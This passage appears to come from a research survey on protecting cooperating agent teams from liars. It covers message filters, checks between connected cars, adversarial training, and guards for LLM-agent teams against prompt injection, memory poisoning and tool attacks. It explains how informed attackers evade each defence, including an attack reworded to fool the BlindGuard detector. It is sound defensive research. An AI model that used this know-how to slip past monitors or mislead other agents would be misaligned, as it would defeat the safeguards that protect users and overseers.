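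The comparison uses the right attacks, but measuring harm by the loss overstates the filter's benefit. Much of the naive liar's very large effect on the loss comes from making the honest agents confident in wrong answers. The best attack lowered the team's accuracy at recognising the aeroplane by 24.8 percentage points without the filter and by 12.7 with it. By that measure, the filter removed about half of the worst-case harm.

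Judged by the paper's aim, the filter did well. It almost completely neutralised the naive and cautious liars. The fully informed liar did less harm with the filter than without it, and far less than the naive liar did to the undefended team. The filter also beat the single-message check when each faced a liar who knew that defence. Designing for naive adversaries did not conflict here with designing for informed ones, because the cross-check was at least as good as the alternatives against both. Even with the filter, though, a team facing an informed liar was wrong more than a third of the time.

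The informed liar in the experiment may also not be the worst possible one. If it began with wild lies, the filter would give them almost no weight, and the liar couldn't learn because small changes to its messages would make no visible difference to the team. Mitchell and colleagues therefore trained it in two stages. They first penalised it for straying from the honest message, which kept its messages close enough to the truth to have some influence, and then removed the penalty. This procedure finds one good attack near the truth but can't show that no better attack exists. The team achieved 63.5% against the best liar that this training found, and a more determined attacker might push that figure lower.

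Mitchell and colleagues also tested each filter on the liar trained against the other. The liar trained to evade the single-message check added 0.312 to the loss against that check, but only 0.008 against the cross-check. The liar trained to evade the cross-check added 0.148 against the cross-check and 0.106 against the single-message check, so the simpler filter did better against this liar. The paper treats these swapped tests as less important and emphasises the asymmetry: changing to the cross-check removed 97.4% of the harm, while changing to the single-message check removed only 28%. That emphasis is fair if the liar knows which filter is running. If a designer isn't sure of that, it also matters that the liar's advantage was partly specific to the filter it had trained against.

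### More liars than the filter allows for

The filter requires a limit on how many liars to consider. Mitchell and colleagues varied both this limit and the actual number of cautious liars in a team of eight.

| Liars present | Filter allows for 1 | Filter allows for 2 | Filter allows for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.8% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| 2 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 52.2% | 53.6% | 70.7% |

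Accuracy collapses as soon as there are more liars than the filter allows for, because of how it computes its weights. If it allows for one liar among eight agents, every combination it evaluates treats at least seven agents as honest, so the eight confidence weights must add up to at least seven. When two agents are lying, the six honest ones can contribute at most six to that total. The two liars must therefore have a combined weight of at least one, however obvious their lies are.

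Allowing for more liars than are present lowers accuracy only slightly. With one liar, raising the limit from one to three reduced accuracy from 76.8% to 75.1%. The main drawback is computing time, since a team of eight has to compare 17 combinations with a limit of one and 577 with a limit of three. A designer who doesn't know the number of liars should set the limit high.

This test used only cautious liars. Mitchell and colleagues expect that a higher limit would not improve the weaker results against fully informed liars. Several informed liars who cooperate might be even worse, because the filter treats each plausible lie as an independent invention. Two neighbouring liars who told the same false story would support each other as honest neighbours do.

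### Covering a map

In the picture task, each agent makes one decision, and the liar only tries to make the others wrong. In the second experiment, six agents move around a grid of 24 by 24 cells, about 60% of which they can enter, and try to visit every free cell as fast as they can. Each agent sees only part of the grid. The liar tries to cover as much of the area as possible by itself, and it has learned to send messages that help it do so at the others' expense.

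Mitchell and colleagues also tried a filter that replaced the weighted sum of the neighbours' messages with their median, taken separately for each number in the messages. They applied it to a team trained to add messages together, so a team trained with the median from the start might have done better.

The table gives the share of the free area covered after 58 steps, the time six ideal agents would need to cover everything.

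| Situation | Whole team | Each honest agent | The liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liar, no filter | 71.9% | 12.0% | – |
| No liar, cross-check | 70.4% | 11.7% | – |
| No liar, median | 50.9% | 8.5% | – |
| No liar, no messages | 45.9% | 7.6% | – |
| Naive liar, no filter | 44.5% | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Naive liar, cross-check | 64.9% | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| Liar trained with the median on, median | 55.9% | 8.4% | 14.0% |
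| Liar trained with the cross-check on, no filter | 52.6% | 7.4% | 15.4% |
| Liar trained with the cross-check on, cross-check | 56.5% | 8.3% | 15.1% |

As in the picture task, the naive liar made honest agents do worse without a filter than if nobody had communicated, and the cross-check restored almost all of what they had lost. Mitchell and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap, between 64.9% and 70.4%, to the liar covering ground poorly once the others ignore its messages, rather than to its lies.

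The liar did much better when it knew about the filter. After 345 steps, the naive liar had covered 13.6% of the area, less than the average honest agent's 17.0%. The fully informed liar had covered 31.0%, and the average honest agent 13.4%. Honest agents facing the informed liar still did better with the filter than without it. But the filter preserved only a small part of the benefit of communicating, since after 58 steps each honest agent had covered 8.3%, not much more than the 7.6% that agents cover without any messages.

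The median and the cross-check performed about equally well against liars that had trained against them. Mitchell and colleagues classify the median's opponent as naive, but they trained it with the median switched on, which is the kind of experience that makes a liar fully informed. Against liars trained this way, teams covered 55.9% with the median and 56.5% with the cross-check, and each honest agent covered 8.4% and 8.3% respectively. The cross-check does better in the other cases, because it barely reduces an honest team's performance, while the median removes most of the benefit of the messages. That is a strong reason to choose the cross-check if a designer thinks informed liars are rare, but it isn't evidence that the cross-check is stronger against them.

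Here too, the informed adversary may not have been as strong as possible. During its training, all agents could compare messages with each other, but in the evaluation they could do so only within a limited radius. The researchers note that the unlimited comparison in training made manipulation harder to learn.

### Consistency checks between cars

Since 2020, much of the work on this kind of filter has concerned cars that share sensor data so that each can detect vehicles that are hidden from it or too far away. The checks use the same principle as the Gaussian process: honest cars that look at the same stretch of road should agree about what is on it. Few of the papers that propose these checks test them against an attacker who knows about them.

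Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, introduced a check named ROBOSAC. A car first detects objects with its own sensors alone. It then picks a random group of teammates, detects objects again with their data included, and compares the results. If the two results differ too much, it assumes that the group contains an attacker and tries another. When a share $\eta$ of teammates are attackers, the probability that at least one of $N$ random groups of size $s$ contains none is

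$$1 - \left[1 - (1-\eta)^s\right]^N$$

With one attacker among five teammates and groups of three, seven attempts give a 99% chance of drawing at least one group without the attacker. In the tests, the standard score for detection accuracy (out of 100) was 39.7 when the car trusted every teammate, 63.5 when it used only its own sensors and 77.3 with ROBOSAC.

Like Hu and colleagues, Li and colleagues tested naive white-box attackers, who know the detection model but don't account for the check. The formula doesn't help against attackers who do. It gives the probability that the car will find a group without attackers, but the car can also accept a group containing an attacker whose lies change the result only slightly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that future attackers might find changes that are dangerous but subtle enough to get through, though they say they knew of no such attacks.

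Such attacks soon appeared. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four checks, including two that members of the team had helped design. The table shows how often each check defeated an attack. The basic attack disrupts detection everywhere. The other two each insert one fake vehicle, and the last bases the vehicle's place and timing on the data that honest cars share.

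| Check | Basic attack | Earlier targeted attack | Attack that uses shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 100% | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| CP-Guard | 100% | 18.1% | 17.2% |
| GCP | 100% | 12.2% | 13.0% |
| CAD | 100% | 83.5% | 32.0% |

ROBOSAC, CP-Guard and GCP resemble the size threshold in the picture task. They caught every crude attack but missed most attacks that merely kept the disturbance small. Extra information barely helped the attacker, because these defences already missed most of those attacks. CAD resembles the cross-check in that it still worked against the targeted attack and failed only against a better-informed attacker.

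CAD comes from *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023). Each car sends the others a map marking areas as free, occupied or out of its view. If the shared data show a vehicle where an honest car sees empty road, the receiver raises an alarm. The attacker in the main experiments knew about this check and falsified its own map to match its lies. CAD still detected between 81% and 84% of the attacks, according to the paper's table of results (the text gives a figure of around 90%).

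The designers also considered an attacker who tries to make the maps useless by creating as many contradictions as possible. A car always trusts its own map, so it can fall back on that one. The detection rate for fake objects, which also counts honest mistakes, would then fall from 80–85% to 70–78%. The maps protect only areas that at least one honest car can see, but the designers thought this a small risk because honest cars covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim.

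The same researchers adapted their attack to CARLO, an older check on laser-scanner data. CARLO's detection rate fell from 77.7% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate rose from 3.9% to 14.7%, while the attack's success rate fell by only 5.6%. After a further change, CARLO did little better than guessing.

CAD had passed a test against adaptive attackers before Tao and colleagues reduced its success rate to 32.0%. Both groups' attackers took CAD into account, but the designers' attacker lied about its own map, while the later one used the maps shared by other cars. Those maps were available because CAD requires honest cars to broadcast what they can and can't see. CAD still stopped about twice as many of these attacks as the other three checks did, so sharing maps weakened it without making it worse than its rivals. A designer who reads that a defence survived an informed attacker should therefore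 check which attacker was used, because the one its developers thought of is often not the most dangerous.

The attack was much less effective against CAD when it made real vehicles disappear. CAD stopped 78.2% of those attempts, compared with 90.1% for the earlier attack. An attacker can choose where to put a fake vehicle, but it has to hide a real one where it already is. When Tao and colleagues let the attacker place fake vehicles in a region 50 metres across instead of 15, CAD's success rate fell from 40.2% to 14.8%.

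An attacker who knows the defences has to keep its lies small, but it can do harm without inventing or hiding anything. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studied attacks that make a real vehicle seem to be about half a metre from its true position. CAD, which Zhang and Mao had both worked on, and four other checks largely missed the attack, detecting fewer than 13% of cases. LUCIA, a check that computes how far to trust each car, lowered the attacker's trust score only from 0.509 to 0.494. In simulated driving, errors of this size caused unnecessary braking in 75% of 12 scenarios, because the victim's software mistakenly identified a vehicle as moving into its lane.

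Zhang and colleagues propose a check that looks only at the data around objects that could affect the car's next move. It detected 58% to 84% of these attacks, with false alarms in 5% of cases. They argue that an attacker who made even smaller changes to escape this check too could no longer move the object reliably. Mitchell and colleagues would judge a filter in the same way, by how much harm an attack can do while avoiding detection. Zhang and colleagues say the contest between attack and defence is still open.

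As in the example with zero correlation, checks between cars are weakest where only one car can see. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* found that, for objects outside the victim's own view, ROBOSAC's check left the attack almost as strong as if there had been no defence. Cars share data to learn about these objects, so a car that discarded everything it couldn't confirm would be safe from lies about them but would gain little from its teammates.

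A filter can also gather more evidence by watching for longer, as Mitchell and colleagues suggested for theirs. When the attack by Tao and colleagues had to keep a fake vehicle in view for three further frames, CAD's success rate rose from 32.0% to 63.2%. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) bases its check on comparing successive frames. It divides the cars into two random groups and compares each group's detections with the last result the defence accepted as honest. Honest results had an average similarity of about 0.8 from one frame to the next, while results under attack rarely exceeded 0.3. But those attacks changed the scene abruptly, and an attacker who moved a vehicle by a few centimetres per frame would probably score much closer to 0.8.

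## Does training the defence against a learning attacker solve the problem?

Several of the consistency checks between cars worked until somebody designed an attack to evade them. One response is to train the defence against an attacker that is learning to beat it. Each improves in response to the other, so by the end of training the team has already faced many of the attacks an informed adversary might try.

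### A filter trained on one liar

Xue and colleagues tried this with teams trained by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their message filter first uses a detector to estimate the probability that each message needs repair. A second network, the reconstructor, then replaces suspicious messages with an estimate of what an honest sender would have sent.

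One agent was first trained to lie to the undefended team. Its behaviour was then frozen, and the filter was trained on its messages. The detector learned partly from the team's reward and partly from labels marking which messages were false. The reconstructor learned to bring each altered message as close as possible to the original. It was also trained to leave honest messages unchanged, so that a false alarm would do little damage.

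Repairing a message is harder than dropping it. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* that a useful message contains information the receiver lacks, so nobody can restore it once an attacker has replaced it. Xue and colleagues' attacker, however, adds its lie to the honest message or blends the two, which may leave some honest content for the reconstructor to recover.

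In one task, three predators hunt six prey on a small grid and can catch one only if at least two of them act together. A failed attempt carries no penalty in one version and a half-point penalty in the other. Random changes to the messages hardly affected the team, but an attacker trained to send misleading messages lowered its score by 40% without the penalty and 33% with it. With the filter on, the score rose back towards its no-attack level. In an easy traffic task, the trained attacker cut the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%.

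The researchers then froze the filter and let the liar resume training against it. The predators' score fell again, by about 30% in the first version and 20% in the second. The filter had almost completely neutralised the liar before this extra training, but gave much weaker protection afterwards. It's hard to say exactly how much protection remained, because the researchers had stopped the liar's original training once the undefended team's score reached a preset level. The 40% and 33% may therefore understate what the best attack on that team could do.

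### Training as a game

Retraining the filter on the improved liar would only start another round, and the new filter might forget how to stop the old lies. Xue and colleagues instead treat the contest as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the team gains the attacker loses. If $U(d,a)$ is the team's expected score with defence $d$ under attack $a$, they look for the defence with the best worst case:

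$$\max_d \min_a U(d,a)$$

They approximate it with a method called policy-space response oracles, which keeps a growing collection of attacks and filters. In an invented example, the collection contains two of each, and the team's scores are:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 40 | 28 |
| Filter 2 | 30 | 38 |

A team that always uses filter 1 is guaranteed only 28, and one that always uses filter 2 is guaranteed 30. If it picks filter 1 at random 40% of the time and filter 2 otherwise, it expects 34 against either attack. The attacker's best mix is half A and half B. The attacker then trains a new attack, C, against the team's mix of filters, and the team trains a new filter against the attacker's mix of attacks. The method adds both to the table, recalculates the best mixes, and repeats the process until neither side's training produces anything better.

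The score of 34 is safe against A and B only. Attack C might push it down to 31. If $A_T$ is the set of attacks that training has produced and $A$ is the set of all possible attacks, then for any defence

$$\min_{a \in A} U(d,a) \le \min_{a \in A_T} U(d,a)$$

A team's worst score in training is therefore an optimistic estimate of its true worst case. Failing to find a better attack doesn't prove that none exists, as in Mitchell and colleagues' test with a fully informed liar.

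The next table shows the team's average score under attack when it uses a filter trained on one liar and when it uses the mix of filters from the game. Higher scores are better, and the traffic scores are negative because they count delays and collisions.

| Task | Filter trained on one liar | Mix from the game |
|---|---|---|
| Predators, failed attempts free | 40.74 | 41.75 |
| Predators, failed attempts penalised | 31.91 | 35.38 |
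| Traffic, easy | −4.24 | −4.08 |
| Traffic, hard | −9.80 | −9.33 |
| StarCraft II, three exploding units | 11.32 | 12.36 |
| StarCraft II, one scout and two fighters | 16.33 | 17.70 |

The mix did better in all six tasks, by a modest 2% to 11%. The paper doesn't report the test that had exposed the single filter's weakness, in which the defence is frozen and a liar keeps training against it. The game probably makes the defence harder to exploit, but the results don't show how much a persistent liar could still achieve.

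### What the learning liar knew

Xue and colleagues call their setting black-box because they consider an attacker with complete knowledge unrealistic in many situations. Their attacker never sees the filter's design or internal values. But when it trains with the filter running, it learns which messages still lower the team's reward, so its attack is adaptive, and Mitchell and colleagues would class it as fully informed. Although black-box attackers are supposed to be weaker, this one is a harder test of a defence than Hu and colleagues' "white-box" attacker, which ignored the detector.

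A liar that learns only from rewards is still a limited kind of informed adversary. It can't calculate which small change to a message would fool the filter, so it has to find one by trial and error. An attacker with the filter's code could search more efficiently and might find lies that this one missed.

Mitchell and colleagues tested their Gaussian-process filter against optimised liars, but Xue and colleagues wrongly describe it as a defence against "random attacks" whose performance against deliberately designed ones is unclear. The mistake matters because neither Xue and colleagues nor the later papers on trained defences discussed here included the filter in their experiments. This work therefore doesn't show whether a trained defence protects a team from informed liars better than the older filter does.

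### Which attackers to train on

A team trained against one attacker may learn to resist little beyond that attacker. Yuan, Chen and colleagues therefore train the team against a population of attackers, using a method they call MA3C (*Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, 2023). The attackers can alter every message between every pair of agents, but only by a limited amount. After each round of attacker training, a new attacker joins the population if its effect on the team's behaviour differs enough from the effects of existing attackers. If its effect is too similar to an existing attacker's, only the more damaging of the two stays. In each training episode, the team faces a randomly chosen member of the population.

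In testing, the finished teams faced attackers they had not met in training. In the Hallway tasks, agents in separate corridors must reach a goal at the same moment. In the gold tasks, the one agent that can see the gold must guide the others to it. The table gives success rates in percent. Its last four columns show results under attack, broken down by what the team had trained against.

| Task | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, MA3C | Nothing | Random noise | One attacker | MA3C |
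|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two corridors | 100 | 94 | 9 | 61 | 63 | 91 |
| Hallway, three corridors | 100 | 97 | 0 | 13 | 88 | 98 |
| StarCraft II, two fighters | 81 | 86 | 26 | 51 | 28 | 67 |
| StarCraft II, ten exploding units | 63 | 62 | 57 | 54 | 61 | 62 |
| Gold, four regions | 88 | 87 | 38 | 41 | 81 | 81 |
| Gold, nine regions | 82 | 82 | 30 | 48 | 76 | 76 |

Random noise was poor preparation for a trained attacker. In the three-corridor task, a team trained on noise succeeded every time against noise but only 13% of the time against a trained attacker. Training on a population of attackers was clearly better than training on one in the first StarCraft task. It made no difference in the gold tasks, although single-attacker training had an advantage there because the team also practised against that attacker's earlier versions. Having more attackers isn't enough without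 variety. When Yuan and colleagues dropped the rule that favours unusual attackers, success in the four-region gold task fell to 68%, below the rate for training on one attacker.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, observe that teams often depend on a few channels. In one system, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication. They train the team against an adversary that blocks channels rather than sending false messages. The adversary earns more reward for hurting the team more and for blocking fewer channels. The team responds by spreading its communication more evenly.

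For the tests, Ma and colleagues switched to false messages, some random and others from an attacker that learned to minimise the team's reward. The team had seen neither kind in training, so this tests whether robustness carries over more stringently than a new attacker of a familiar type would. They tested two communication methods on four tasks each. The learned attack lowered win rates by 46 to 57 percentage points for teams without the special training, and by 21 to 27 for teams with it. In StarCraft II, for instance, the training raised one team's win rate under attack from 27.8% to 60.4%. Spreading reliance in this way roughly halved the harm, but it can't help much when only one agent has the information that the others need.

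Yu and colleagues go back to judging individual messages, but they let the receiver use what it knows from its own experience. If a message says that the target is in a place the receiver has already searched, the receiver has good reason to doubt it. Each message produces a list of preferences, one for every action the receiver could take. The receiver multiplies this list by a weight between 0 and 1 and adds it to its own:

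$$v_i = b_i + \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\, p_{ij}$$

Here $b_i$ is the list of preferences that receiver $i$ forms without messages, $p_{ij}$ is the list that sender $j$'s message suggests, and $w_{ij}$ is that message's weight. The higher an action's total in $v_i$, the more likely the receiver is to choose it. As with Mitchell and colleagues' confidence weights, a liar's weight doesn't increase when the receiver distrusts another sender.

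The network that sets the weights learns from examples labelled reliable or unreliable. A message is labelled reliable if it favours the action the receiver would choose without an attack. The label depends on the message's usefulness rather than its honesty, so a harmless lie can be labelled reliable and a misleading truth unreliable.

Yu and colleagues trained their defence against random false messages and against ones calculated from full knowledge of the agents to steer the receiver away from its best action. They tested it against added noise, the most damaging of ten random messages, and harmful messages calculated by two other methods. Their defence did best overall in three tasks. They emphasise that it had no prior information about the test attacks, but the calculated ones had the same goal as an attack used in training, so they were similar to it. Yu and colleagues also don't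 say whether those calculated attacks took the weights into account. An attacker who did so would look for harmful messages that still received a high weight. They acknowledge that their defence, like the cross-check, is weaker when messages are likely to carry unique information.

### What the training costs when nobody lies

Training against attacks can make a team too distrustful of messages or worse at its task. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, teams trained against one attacker succeeded only 52% and 67% of the time in the two Hallway tasks when there was no attack, compared with 100% after ordinary training. Results varied so much between runs that some of these teams probably failed to learn the task. When teams trained against a varied population of attackers, their success rates without an attack were 6 and 3 points lower than after ordinary training in the Hallway tasks, and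 at most 1 point lower in the other tasks.

Yu and colleagues found that conventional adversarial training, in which agents practise under attack, slightly reduced clean performance. Their method avoided this loss, and in one task it beat the undefended team. Their policy first learns the task without attacks, and the separate network then learns to set the weights.

Ma and colleagues report that clean performance improved by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the team and task. Some of the gain may come from the additional training, though more even communication could also have helped. When they tested Xue and colleagues' defence on the same teams, its effect on clean performance ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1 point. They attribute the loss in one task to the filter "repairing" messages that were already correct.

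These drawbacks are mostly small enough that a designer could accept them even if informed adversaries were rare. The protection may be weaker than it appears, though, if the tests did not search thoroughly for successful attacks.

### How much the test attack matters

Xue and colleagues' defence looks much weaker in Ma and colleagues' experiments than in the original paper. The learned attack lowered most teams' win rates by about 50 points, and the defence raised them by only 0.3 to 9.7 points. The tasks and underlying teams were different, and researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. But the result would also make sense if a defence trained against one set of attackers protected poorly against others.

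The learned attack in those experiments may have been weak. In the traffic task, it reduced one undefended team's win rate to 45.8%, while random messages reduced it to 43.6%. An attacker trained to do the most damage should do much more damage than random messages, so this one had apparently not found the most harmful lies. The specially trained teams' true worst-case win rates could therefore be lower than the reported figures.

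Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, show how large such differences can be. They had full knowledge of how the agents worked, and attacked undefended teams by altering the messages to one victim at a time. In one task, up to 20 cars shared their observations while crossing four junctions. Without an attack, the cars averaged 0.14 collisions per episode. The table compares three attacks that had the same limit on how much they could change each message.

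| How the attack picks its victims and moments | Attacked steps in which the victim's action changed | Collisions, attacking about 25% of steps | Collisions, attacking about 75% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio between the values of the victim's best and worst actions | 100% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Gap between those values | 96% | 8.1 | 22.0 |
| Standen and colleagues' method, one version | 99% | 13.6 | 15.3 |

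The ratio and gap attacks alter messages in the same way and differ only in when they strike and whom they target. Someone who tested the team with only the ratio attack would have concluded that the team was almost immune. Yet that attack had a perfect success rate, if success means changing what the victim does. It rarely did harm because a car can often stop or go at the wrong moment without hitting anything. A designer should therefore measure the harm to the task as well as the attacker's success rate.

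No single attack was the strongest in every scenario. Standen and colleagues report that their attack did the most damage in half of 30 test scenarios, where it was on average 42% more effective than the older attacks. However, when the attacker struck in about 75% of steps, the older gap-based attack caused more collisions. Some attacks helped the team, including one that raised its score in a navigation task from 0.68 to 1.38, which suggests that the team hadn't learned the task very well.

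Standen and colleagues show that a vulnerable team can look safe when it is tested against a single weak attack. The same could happen in a test of a trained defence, but they tested no defences, so their results don't show that any trained defence fails.

### Robust against which liars?

Training can also protect a team against some attacks it has not practised against. Yuan and colleagues' teams held up against new attackers, and Ma and colleagues' training with blocked channels also reduced the harm from lies. But in each case the robustness depended on something the training had covered, such as disturbances of limited size or the loss of an important channel. Most of the protection disappeared when the training attacks missed what mattered, as random noise did in the Hallway task.

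An informed adversary also has the advantage of moving last. The defence stops learning when its designers install it, but an attacker who obtains a copy can keep training against it. A fair test should let the attacker do this. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), which deals with hostile teammates and not specifically with false messages, freezes the finished team and then trains a new adversary against it. Xue and colleagues did the same to their single filter, and its protection quickly weakened.

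The attackers in Yuan and colleagues' tests were new to the team but not necessarily informed, since an attacker trained against another team would also be new and its attack would still be static. Ma and colleagues' learned attack was meant to adapt to its victim, and even their specially trained teams lost more than 20 points under it. But random messages sometimes did more damage than that attack, so the result doesn't show how those teams would perform against a capable informed adversary.

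On this evidence, training against a learning attacker is worthwhile, especially when the training attackers are varied and performance without an attack barely drops. It makes the defence robust to adversaries similar to those in training and gives some protection against others, but it doesn't give robustness to informed adversaries in general. To find out how a particular trained defence would cope with an informed adversary, a designer should freeze the defence and train several different attackers against it until they stop improving.

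## Do defences for language-model agents hold when the liar adapts its messages?

The teams described so far mostly exchange numbers. Agents built on large language models exchange text, which can contain instructions that the receiver may follow. A lie in text also has no obvious size, so a filter can't catch it by rejecting values that are too large. The safeguards that researchers proposed for such teams in 2025 and 2026 look for other signs that an agent has gone wrong. A sender that knows those signs could try to avoid showing them.

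### How one agent misleads the rest

In the usual experiment, every agent answers the same question, reads its neighbours' answers and writes a new one. This repeats for several rounds, and the team's final answer is often the one that most agents give. If $Q$ is the question and $R_j^{(t)}$ is agent $j$'s answer in round $t$, then agent $i$'s next answer is

$$R_i^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{LLM}\left(Q, \{R_j^{(t)} : j \in N_i\}\right)$$

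The neighbours $N_i$ depend on the shape of the network, which may be a chain, a tree, a star with one agent in the middle, or random.

Researchers mostly test three kinds of attack. Prompt injection plants misleading instructions in the text an agent works from. Memory poisoning plants false records in its stored history or reference material. Tool attacks misuse the outside programs it can operate, for instance to reach private data. An attacker may not need to control an agent, because if one agent relies on a doctored document, even its accurate summary of that document misleads the others.

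The harm grows as the agents talk. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, compromised three agents in a star-shaped team running on GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, the attack success rate on common-sense questions rose from 33.3% after one round to 50.3% after three. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, call honest agents that start repeating the lie "infected". When the researchers neutralised only the original attackers, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when they also treated the infected agents.

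Zhou and colleagues' success rate is the share of agents that behave wrongly, not the share of attempts that succeed. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a review of 197 works on the security of such teams, that "attack success rate" means different things in different papers. The figures below can therefore be compared only within a paper.

### Four ways to spot a bad agent

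BlindGuard looks for answers that differ in meaning from everybody else's. An existing language tool turns each answer into a list of numbers. A small network combines this list with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole team, producing a summary $z_i$. With $N$ agents, the suspicion score is

$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists point in the same direction. The guard cuts the links of the agents with the highest scores. It needs no examples of attacks for its training. It takes records of honest teams, adds random noise to the numbers for some agents, and learns to tell the altered ones from the rest. The principle is that of Mitchell and colleagues' cross-check, but BlindGuard doesn't predict what each agent should be saying from its position. It only expects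 the answers to resemble one another.

INFA-Guard tracks how answers change between rounds, because an infected agent starts out honest and then switches. It learns from labelled attacks. It also relies on infections coming from neighbours. If an agent looks infected but its neighbours look healthy, either it is a false alarm or one of those neighbours is an undetected attacker. The guard replaces attackers with copies of the agent it rates least suspicious, and a language model cleans up the infected agents' answers.

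A third safeguard, AcMAS, ignores the text altogether. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, read the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. They take the activations $h_i$ from the model's last layer at the end of an answer and compare them with an average $\mu$ from normal runs:

$$\delta_i = 1 - \mathrm{sim}(h_i, \mu)$$

If $\delta_i$ exceeds a threshold, AcMAS pushes the agent's activations back towards the average and lets it carry on working.

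*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks messages before agents receive them. One network estimates how a message would affect the recipient and the whole team over several rounds. A second network, trained only on normal runs, reconstructs the predicted state, and a large error suggests that the state is abnormal. SAIGuard then blocks the message if it came from outside, or has the sender rewrite it if somebody altered it on the way between two agents. The idea came from a pilot with six agents, in which a tool attack on one agent changed no single agent's state by more than 3.00% but changed the team's combined state by 51.78%. The size of that gap depends on how the states are combined, and the team's answers didn't necessarily get worse by the same amount.

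The next table gives attack success rates for the first two safeguards after three rounds, in random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents.

| Attack | BlindGuard's tests: no defence | BlindGuard's tests: guard on | INFA-Guard's tests: no defence | INFA-Guard's tests: guard on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 42.0% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 23.3% |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 41.0% | 26.7% | 41.0% | 15.0% |
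| Prompt injection, school mathematics | 14.5% | 6.4% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Tool attack | 39.8% | 17.7% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Memory poisoning | 24.7% | 6.7% | 38.3% | 6.1% |

Both guards also worked with other models. With the much larger Qwen3-235B, INFA-Guard lowered the attack success rate on common-sense questions from 79.3% to 13.4%. In teams of 50 agents under memory poisoning, BlindGuard lowered the rate from 20.9% to 3.8%.

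Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on several open models, in teams of 8 to 80 agents with up to 40% of the agents under attack. They measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of bad agents found with the share of accusations that are correct and has a maximum of 1. AcMAS scored 0.94 when agents worked in rounds and 0.93 when each worked at its own pace. Safeguards that model the message network scored 0.72 and 0.38, respectively. With AcMAS, attacks succeeded 3% of the time and teams completed 97% of their tasks. Teams completed 83% when a safeguard isolated suspects.

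Shi and colleagues report that attacks succeed less often with SAIGuard than with safeguards that wait for a bad answer, and that SAIGuard causes little loss of useful work. Their attacks include prompt injection on school mathematics problems and tool attacks from an existing collection.

Some rival defences made attacks more successful in INFA-Guard's tests. On school mathematics with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time without a defence, 31.3% with AgentSafe, and 35.7% with a version of AgentXposed that expels suspects. The share of questions the majority got right fell from 81.7% without a defence to 71.7% with AgentSafe and 65.0% with AgentXposed. The attackers weren't trying to exploit either defence. Expelling honest agents may explain the AgentXposed result, as in Fang and colleagues' experiments, but poor tuning of the rival methods may also have contributed.

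### Unfamiliar attacks and informed attackers

BlindGuard's full title refers to protection "under Unknown Attacks", meaning attacks with no examples in the guard's training data. The term does not describe how much the attacker knows about the guard.

BlindGuard may still be a reasonable choice for a designer who can't predict the type of attack, even though it does worse against familiar ones. Miao and colleagues compared it with G-Safeguard, a detector that learns from labelled attacks. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a compromised agent as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 50%. Against memory attacks on common-sense questions, G-Safeguard scored 94% to 96% when it had trained on such attacks. When it had trained on prompt injection instead, it scored only 60% to 64%, compared with 73% to 79% for BlindGuard.

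Miao and colleagues also tried one attack aimed at BlindGuard. They reworded the compromised agents' instructions so that false answers would read more like honest ones. The table compares the results with those of the ordinary attack on common-sense questions.

| Network | Ordinary attack, no defence | Ordinary attack, BlindGuard | Adapted attack, BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42.3% | 23.7% | 21.4% |
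| Tree | 33.0% | 24.0% | 27.7% |
| Star | 50.3% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Random | 42.0% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

The adapted attack did better than the ordinary one only in the tree. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the guard is robust, but they give no figure for the adapted attack on an undefended team, so the attack may have been weaker even without the guard.

Rewording the lies also seems to have made them little harder to detect. BlindGuard's AUC was 76–84% against the adapted attack and 75–86% against the ordinary one. The attacker knew the principle of the guard, roughly the limited-knowledge position described earlier, but it made only one change, by hand, and didn't refine it against the guard's scores. Attackers in tests of single-agent defences have searched much harder for ways around them.

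Better lies probably exist. Miao and colleagues examined the guard's mistakes and found that it missed malicious agents that stayed on topic and added plausible-sounding objections. It also flagged honest agents that reasoned in an unusual style. They acknowledge that the guard may fail against careful attacks that stay close to normal answers.

In another test, one compromised agent acted as a decoy, writing something irrelevant to draw attention away from its partners. BlindGuard still lowered the attack's success rate in the star network from 35.7% to 17.3%. But the researchers had set the guard to flag three agents, and exactly three were compromised. The decoy used up only its own place on the list, so it couldn't shield its partners that way.

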